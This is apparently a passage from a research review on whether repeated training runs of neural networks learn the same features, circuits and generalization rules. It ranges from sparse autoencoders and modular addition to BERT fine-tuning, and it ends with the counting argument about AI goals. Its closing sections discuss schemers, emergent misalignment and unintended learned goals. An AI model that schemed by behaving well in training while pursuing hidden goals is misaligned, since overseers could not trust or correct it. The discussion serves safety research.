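The five GPT-2 medium models also had similar proportions of prediction and suppression neurons at each depth, even though most of their neurons had no close counterpart in the other models. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons became the more common of the two near the end.

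The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, but counted universal neurons separately for each pair of models. At the latest point, an average of 5.7% of neurons passed. A threshold of 0.4 would have raised this to 11.3%, and one of 0.6 would have lowered it to 2.4%. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one point in training were still universal at the next.

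Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. This is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the feed-forward neurons. The result needs independent confirmation before it can support the claim that universal neurons account for most of the feed-forward layers' effect on predictions.

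### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to compare, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce the activations of one layer of a larger model. It approximates each list of activations h as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F,

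where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each z says how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps most of the z's at zero for any given input, so each direction should stand for one recognizable feature. A TopK autoencoder does this by keeping only the k largest values. An older type uses ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the z's.

One way to compare two language models is to train an autoencoder on each and count the features they share. But an autoencoder is also a neural network that starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same model may find different features. If they do, differences between autoencoders trained on different models could come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

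Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the size of this problem. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features twice, once by input weights and once by output direction. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. For Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

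The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as the number of autoencoders grew. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another run responded to something unrelated. A single autoencoder therefore misses some features that people can interpret.

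### Type, size and training time

How consistently features recur across runs depends strongly on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table covers autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 60 are active at a time. Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reproduces the activations, where 1 is perfect.

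| Type | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK (the limit applies to a whole batch) | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types that reproduced the activations best also had the fewest stable features. Similarly, within the TopK type, raising the number of active features (k) from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 but lowered the share of stable features from 61.9% to 49.9%.

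In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M. With 8,192 features and three seeds, 64.2% of features recurred in both other runs at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features rarely activated, but even among the active ones, only about 16% recurred.

Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with more features shared a smaller fraction of them, and that longer training increased the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The share of closely matching features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on 5 million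 tokens reproduced the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

Training time may also help explain the lowest figure in this literature. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds, in both original and pruned language models. It counts two features as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This stricter rule alone is unlikely to explain so low a figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches whether or not they required one-to-one pairs.

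More training doesn't remove the disagreement completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Position* (2025) argues more optimistically that suitable design choices can make TopK autoencoders highly consistent. Its reported score of 0.80 is an average correlation between matched features, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages above.

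### What the unstable features are

Unstable features contribute little to an autoencoder's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when they put the reconstruction back into the model. Fragments of words were mentioned in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features.

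The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they span closely similar spaces in different runs, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Different autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. They also reliably found the plane but divided it up differently, so a given direction within it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

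This resembles what Li and colleagues saw in AlexNet, where small groups of channels recurred more reliably than single channels. It also shows why counting shared features can understate the agreement between two autoencoders, since they may describe the same plane in different coordinates.

Matching might also find agreement where there is none. Gerasimov and colleagues checked this by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic methods could still describe them convincingly, so an understandable description is weak evidence that a feature will recur.

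Lim and colleagues checked the matches more directly by testing whether matched features were active on the same tokens. In their autoencoders with k = 64 or 128, the median correlation between matched features was 0.90, while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation. They also found that a feature is more likely to recur if its direction lies close to those of other features in the same autoencoder. They had expected the reverse, since there seem to be more ways to divide a crowded region into features.

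### Separating the tool from the model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) separated the two sources of disagreement in *Towards Universality* by changing one thing at a time. They trained ReLU autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M. For each feature, they used a million tokens of text to find the highest correlation with any feature in a second set of autoencoders. The table gives the average of these highest correlations for three choices of the second set.

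| What the second set of autoencoders describes | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with new autoencoder seeds | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba, a language model with a different architecture | 0.74 |

Perfect agreement would give a score of 1. Most of the shortfall is present even when both sets of features come from the same model, so it comes from the autoencoders. Changing the model's seed lowers the score by only another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.02. By this measure, sets of features from independent language models match nearly as well as sets from the same model.

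Correlations were higher for simple features than for complex ones. The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark. Features with more complex meanings typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such features may respond to the same theme but more strongly to different examples of it. The features most relevant to a model's goals are presumably complex, so the high average is less informative about them.

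Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that paired features from different language models are arranged in similar ways, apart from a rotation. They compared models with up to about 9 billion weights, whereas the Pythia and Mamba models of Wang and colleagues have fewer than 200 million each.

### Induction heads

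Circuits are harder to compare than features because researchers must first work out what each one computes. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and the text now reads "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely.

In a transformer this takes two steps. At each position, a head in an earlier layer records the preceding token. The induction head then attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. When the current token is "Harry", the head attends to the "Potter" that followed the earlier "Harry" and copies it.

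Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form at a similar point early in training in transformers of many sizes. The models therefore converge in both the computation they learn and when they learn it, but two runs can have different numbers of induction heads, in different layers and with different weights.

Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state. The circuit differs in that Mamba often stores the information about a token one position late, when it processes the next token. Similar circuits probably form in such different architectures more because the training text is full of repetition than because of either network's design.

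### Modular addition

For very small tasks, researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm and compare it across runs. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 10, the sum of 8 and 6 is 3. A network is trained on some of the possible sums and has to complete the rest.

Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small transformer learned to do this with trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is how many numbers there are and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying sines and cosines:

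cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The score for each possible answer c is

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other one, if p is prime. With p = 11 and k = 1, the best wrong answer scores 0.84, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 3 gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer 0.70. Using several frequencies therefore makes the answer much clearer.

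Different runs use different frequencies because nothing in the full addition table favours one over another. Multiplying every number by 3 only reorders the 11 numbers, and it keeps every sum correct because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). So a network that uses frequency 3 is the same as one that uses frequency 1, but with the numbers relabelled. The choice of frequency depends on chance details such as the initial weights and which sums are in the training data. With p = 113, the size that Nanda and colleagues studied, there are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to choose five.

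Neuron matching can't undo this difference. It reorders the hidden neurons but doesn't relabel the inputs and outputs, so two networks with different frequencies still give different scores to the wrong answers. A test based only on neuron matching would show little similarity between them, even though they use the same method and give the same answers.

### Clocks and pizzas

Sometimes the method itself varies. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks use the method above, which they called the clock, while others use one they called the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies in the direction halfway between the two points, or in the opposite direction, so the network still has to double the angle.

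It can do this with absolute values, which take two ReLU neurons each, as in the |x| example. For any angle x, |cos x| − |sin x| is close to cos 2x, and the two are equal at every multiple of 45 degrees. The resulting score is approximately

score(c) ≈ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, because the average of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre of the circle and gives little indication of direction. With p = 11, two numbers that differ by 5 give a strength of only 0.14 at frequency 1, but 0.96 at frequency 2. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that a pair with low strength at one can have high strength at another.

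Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or initial weights could determine which method it learned, and that some networks used both at once. Networks whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally, in effect averaging them, tended to learn the pizza method. Both methods can answer every sum correctly, but a pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, so researchers can use the networks' scores to tell the methods apart even when the answers are the same.

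### Group composition

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is the set of all ways to shuffle five objects, where the task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. They proposed a general algorithm in which the network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives the highest score to the operation whose inverse matrix cancels the product. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

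Each group has a limited number of basic matrix representations, and the group of shuffles of five objects has seven. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently used this algorithm, but that which representations each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called this "mixed evidence" for universality, and Gurnee and colleagues repeat that description.

Relabelling explains less of the variation here than it does in modular addition. The seven representations range in size from single numbers to 6 × 6 matrices, so renaming the shuffles can't turn most of them into one another. Different runs learn different sets of representations, which suggests that training doesn't always lead to the simplest sufficient set.

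This theory can predict before training which family a network's solution will probably belong to, but not which member of the family it will be. For these tasks, knowing the family is enough to predict the answers, because the set of questions is finite and every successful member answers them all the same way. Language and image tasks have no such finite set, so two members of a family could agree on all the training data and still give different answers elsewhere.

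## How repeated runs behave on unfamiliar inputs

Two training runs that do equally well on familiar data may have learned different rules. Researchers check for this by testing the resulting models on inputs where those rules would give different answers. These tests bear more directly on goals than other evidence about convergence does, because an unintended goal may show only on such inputs.

### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

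In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so they are spawned runs. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

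On new MNLI examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 runs and 526 by none.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. The table shows accuracy in percent on five kinds of sentence pair for which this assumption gives the wrong answer. A model that always used the shortcut would score 0, and one that guessed would score 50.

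| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
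| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Runs that were almost equally accurate on MNLI behaved very differently on simple sentences, even though they shared all of their pretraining. Averaged over the five kinds of pair, the runs scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%. They all tended to rely on word overlap, though the seed affected how strongly, and no run came close to classifying all of these sentence pairs correctly.

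McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where each run ends up. They expect runs to be more alike if the model has stronger inductive biases or the training data has a wider range of sentence structures.

They also describe an earlier experiment with six types of network, each trained 100 times on artificial data consistent with either of two rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run. Other types strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the second rule in others. Whether runs agree on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

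### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary tests don't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed may determine how they behave on other kinds of data.

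They contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which an unintended rule works best on the training data. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped it predict the right label, so any network that fitted the data as well as possible would have used them. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two problems, because a structural failure should appear in every run, while underspecification makes the runs differ.

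D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in two groups of image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different seeds. They also ran fine-tuning 30 times from a single checkpoint of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

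| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On some kinds of damaged image, accuracy varied more than ten times as much between runs as it did on ordinary images. A run's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones, nor did its accuracy on one kind of damage reliably predict its accuracy on another. The run with the best test score may therefore not be the most robust.

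The runs also disagreed more often on individual images. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Part of this increase comes from the lower accuracy, since networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models. They fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random initialization. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the runs' accuracy varied more than on the standard test set. Two runs whose probabilities were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. Evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than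 overall, but sampling noise could explain most of this, and D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory.

### Variation from each stage of training

Differences between language models can arise during pretraining or later training. To separate the two, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, from five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each of several tasks. All 100 models fine-tuned on MNLI scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on that task, but they again varied widely on HANS and other tests for reliance on shortcuts.

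For each test, D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variation between the five pretrained models with the variation among fine-tunings of the same one. Its expected value is about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained model, the standard estimate of pretraining's share of the variance is

share = (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20).

On HANS, F is 4.95, so the pretraining seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance and fine-tuning for the rest. The pretraining seed's share is around half for MNLI pairs with added spelling errors or a meaningless negation. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretrained models, but they show that both stages matter and that their relative importance depends on the behaviour being tested.

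One of the tests measured gender stereotypes. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, the models' choices correlated with the share of women in the occupation mentioned. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, although their accuracy on the ordinary version of the task only ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. Models with the same pretraining tended to have similar correlations, and by the same calculation, pretraining accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

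Fine-tuning can also make runs differ on familiar inputs. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. After removing the noise caused by the test set's limited size, he estimates that true accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.21 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Picking the best of several runs would therefore improve BERT-large's true accuracy, but hardly change BERT-base's.

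*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public record of repeated pretraining. It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size, including the original Pythia runs. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models.

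Individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. For questions with four options that the models choose equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so this corresponds to the same answer on 62.5% of questions. Agreement reached this level after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps and then stayed there, even as each model's own answers became more settled. It had been higher earlier, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at that point.

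The two outlier runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with lower accuracy. Their weight statistics became unusual long before their scores fell. But these statistics couldn't reliably predict a run's final accuracy until at least 120,000 steps, so most of the training was still necessary.

PolyPythias also shows that runs can score differently on a test without behaving differently. Scores for gender bias varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests. The same caution applies to D'Amour and colleagues' comparison of their five pretrained BERT models on StereoSet, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard.

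Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can introduce further variation between runs. A model's early outputs determine its rewards, which affect what it produces next, so two runs with the same prompts can end up learning from different examples. Experiments on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning don't measure this effect.

Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning would also help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A particular case could come from the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuning seed. We can't separate these possibilities by studying one misaligned model, but we could by using D'Amour and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning several pretrained models many times each.

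### Clusters of fine-tuned models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether models that behave differently lie in different basins. They measured the MNLI loss on the straight line between each pair of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. They also fine-tuned BERT 100 times on QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, and 48 times on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

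An ordinary loss barrier compares the loss along the line between two models with the loss at its two ends, so it can miss a rise that comes after the loss has fallen below both ends. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 1.0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0. The barrier over the whole line is zero, but the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.4. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line, and group models that have small gaps between them.

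The 100 MNLI models formed a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12. The smaller cluster behaved like a bag-of-words model, whose output depends on which words a sentence contains but not on how they fit together. Its mean accuracy on the HANS pairs that violate the word-overlap rule was 9.6%, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. On MNLI, the smaller cluster's mean accuracy was 83.9% and the larger cluster's was 84.4%.

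The larger cluster had a different weakness. Its models tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, a shortcut that requires some knowledge of grammar. For example, this shortcut wrongly infers "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the clusters as using different strategies, rather than one being better at language in general.

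Judging by their sizes, means and standard deviations, the clusters account for only about 30% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger cluster, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so models in the same cluster can still behave quite differently.

The other two tasks give weaker support. The two QQP clusters had mean scores of 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a test with scrambled word order, so their strategies can't differ much on that test. Ordinary QQP performance predicted a model's cluster better than performance on the scrambled test did. On CoLA, the one model that lay apart from the other 47 was better than average on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model is too few to establish a pattern.

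Neuron order probably doesn't explain these barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head and found that the neurons already corresponded, which is plausible because all the models started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that a better reordering might still exist.

They also saved the QQP models at three points during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved towards the larger cluster, while those near a cluster's centre became more firmly part of it. Early measurements might therefore predict a run's final strategy. Plain distance between the weights also separated the clusters well, so it is unclear whether barriers have any special connection to behaviour.

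### What a barrier says about mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) propose a more general link between barriers and mechanisms in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They treat each input as the result of several independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to a factor if randomly changing that factor while keeping the others fixed doesn't increase the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors.

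By this definition, the two networks that classify coloured shapes have different mechanisms, because one is invariant to shape and the other to colour. The definition concerns only how a network responds to changes in the input, so two networks could count as similar even if they compute their answers by different steps.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if they can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order. Equivalently, two networks with the same invariances should be linearly connected after suitable matching. The researchers show this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and otherwise rely on experiments.

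The conjecture has to be limited to networks produced by training, because Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that have the same invariances but can't be connected.

Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image to control which mechanisms their networks learned. The box's position indicated the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on the original images used the objects. Both groups did well on images with boxes. The researchers then tested the networks after removing the box, moving it at random, or replacing the picture while leaving the box in place.

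On images with boxes, curved paths connected the two kinds of network with low loss, but straight paths did not, even after activation matching. This fits the conjecture. However, the networks were trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the seed alone would produce different mechanisms.

Another experiment fine-tuned a network that used the box on images without boxes. With small or medium step sizes, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and still relied on the box when a box was present. Larger steps led to a barrier and changed the mechanism. Any fine-tuning of a network that had ignored the pictures completely did the same, because that network had to learn to use them.

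Lubana and colleagues used this pattern to design a method for changing a network's mechanism. The method trains the network on clean images while raising the loss on the straight line back to the original network. It also makes the last hidden layer respond similarly to images of the same class with and without boxes. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, using 2,500 clean images and starting from a network trained with boxes in 60% of its images. Accuracy is in percent, and in the last row the class indicated by the box counts as correct.

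| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Correct box | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box moved at random | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Correct box, picture replaced | 83.4 | 8.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a network that did well on clean images but still relied on the box when one was present. A developer who tested it only on clean images would have concluded that the problem was gone. The new method almost completely removed this reliance. This only partly supports the conjecture, because one component of the method directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues report that both components were necessary.

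Lubana and colleagues point out that linearly connected networks can still use different mechanisms. Suppose a linear model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both always equal y in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, as does every mixture of them. There is therefore no barrier between the two models, even though one uses only x₁ and the other only x₂.

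### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more repeatable?

One argument extends these results to large language models. Its premise is that linear connectivity is a sign of shared mechanisms, so fine-tuning has low path dependence when all its runs are linearly connected. Fine-tuned BERT models split into clusters, while fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which have the same architecture but longer pretraining, show no clear clusters. The proposed explanation is that RoBERTa is closer to convergence, the point at which further training barely changes a model. Large language models often see most of their training text only once, which leaves them far from convergence, like BERT. Fine-tuning them should therefore be path-dependent, with different seeds leading to different mechanisms.

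The proposed explanation is that a partly trained model has many features that could serve the new task equally well, and which ones fine-tuning uses depends on chance. With more pretraining, one set of features would stand out and every run would use it. If so, developers could make fine-tuning more repeatable by pretraining the base model for longer.

The evidence for this is weak. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa models, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT models, so the lack of clusters did not mean that the runs were linearly connected. RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so the length of pretraining may not be why the clusters were missing.

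Kwok and colleagues later tested the effect of pretraining length more directly. In their small experiments with BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining tended to raise the barriers between fine-tuned copies, contrary to the argument.

PolyPythias provides a less direct test because it covers only pretraining. Its 410-million-weight models trained for about 30 times longer than a well-known scaling rule recommends for that size. If longer training favored one set of features, agreement between seeds should have kept rising, but it stayed roughly constant over most of training.

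The fine-tuning recipe also affects how strongly runs cluster. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new classifier alone before adjusting the rest of the network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training only the classifier is a convex problem, so every run begins the second stage from nearly the same place. The 100 BERT runs show that fine-tuning can be path-dependent in small language models. It may be in large ones too, but the length of pretraining doesn't reliably predict how path-dependent it will be.

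### Traits that pass between models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, when a teacher model with a strong preference for cats generates lists of numbers, a student model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer cats more. The researchers reported that this depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. If so, the numbers carry information that only a model with nearly the same weights can learn.

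A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose both models start with weights w, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student learns to copy them by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The inner product of this step with δ is

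δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer comes from δ alone, so the argument fails.

Later experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) complicate this account. Traits still passed between Pythia models with 160 million weights, including several from PolyPythias, when the initial weights, the data order, or both were different. Traits also passed in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million weights, which can't share initial weights because their layers have different sizes.

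This suggests that independent runs learn some of the same incidental associations, such as a slight link between a preference and certain numbers. These associations may come from the training text. However, preferences also passed between models pretrained on different collections of text when the student learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, so shared training data can't be the only explanation in that case.

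*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping the original weights fixed and adding a restricted adjustment, whose rank determines how many independent directions it can use. Transfer of the trait was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. It also depended on whether the model received the same kind of instructions during testing as during fine-tuning.

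The two papers address different questions, so both could be right. Traits may pass between independently trained models, but only under particular fine-tuning conditions. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's outputs can't rely on a different seed to prevent the new model from inheriting the older one's traits.

### When every run learns the same wrong rule

Runs can also agree on a rule nobody intended, as the BERT experiment shows. All 100 models got almost every passive sentence wrong, treating "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying that the student stopped the doctor. HANS has 15 kinds of sentence pair for which one of its three shortcuts gives the wrong answer, and on at least five of those kinds no run scored above 5%.

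This agreement could come from the MNLI data, from the pretrained BERT model that all the runs started from, or from both. If it comes from BERT, changing the fine-tuning seed will not remove it, but independently pretrained models might behave differently. If it comes from the data, as with the ink marks around skin lesions, even independent runs will tend to share it.

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images that contained a box. When the box always indicated the class, the networks learned to use it and ignored the rest of the picture, because the box was the simpler cue. A network could similarly learn an unintended goal if it were simpler than the intended one and earned just as much reward in training.

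Comparing runs is still useful for finding rules that the training data did not determine. If runs disagree about a sentence or a photograph, developers know they need to decide which behaviour is right and add examples of it. But comparing the 100 BERT models would not have exposed their shared failure on passive sentences.

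## Gradient descent compared with random sampling

To predict a wrong rule that every run will learn, researchers need to know which solutions a training method tends to find among the many that fit the training data. If training is like picking a random program that fits the data, the most common kind of solution is the most likely result. Some researchers have used this reasoning to predict what goals future AI systems will have.

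### The counting argument

In this debate, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it plans to pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

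Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out this argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. He finds a looser version more compelling, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Hubinger also counts the models of each kind in his talk on deceptive alignment.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, parody the counting argument by using it to reach a false conclusion, that training should nearly always produce networks that memorize. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that only memorizes its training examples can give any output on other inputs, so there are more functions of the second kind.

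They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

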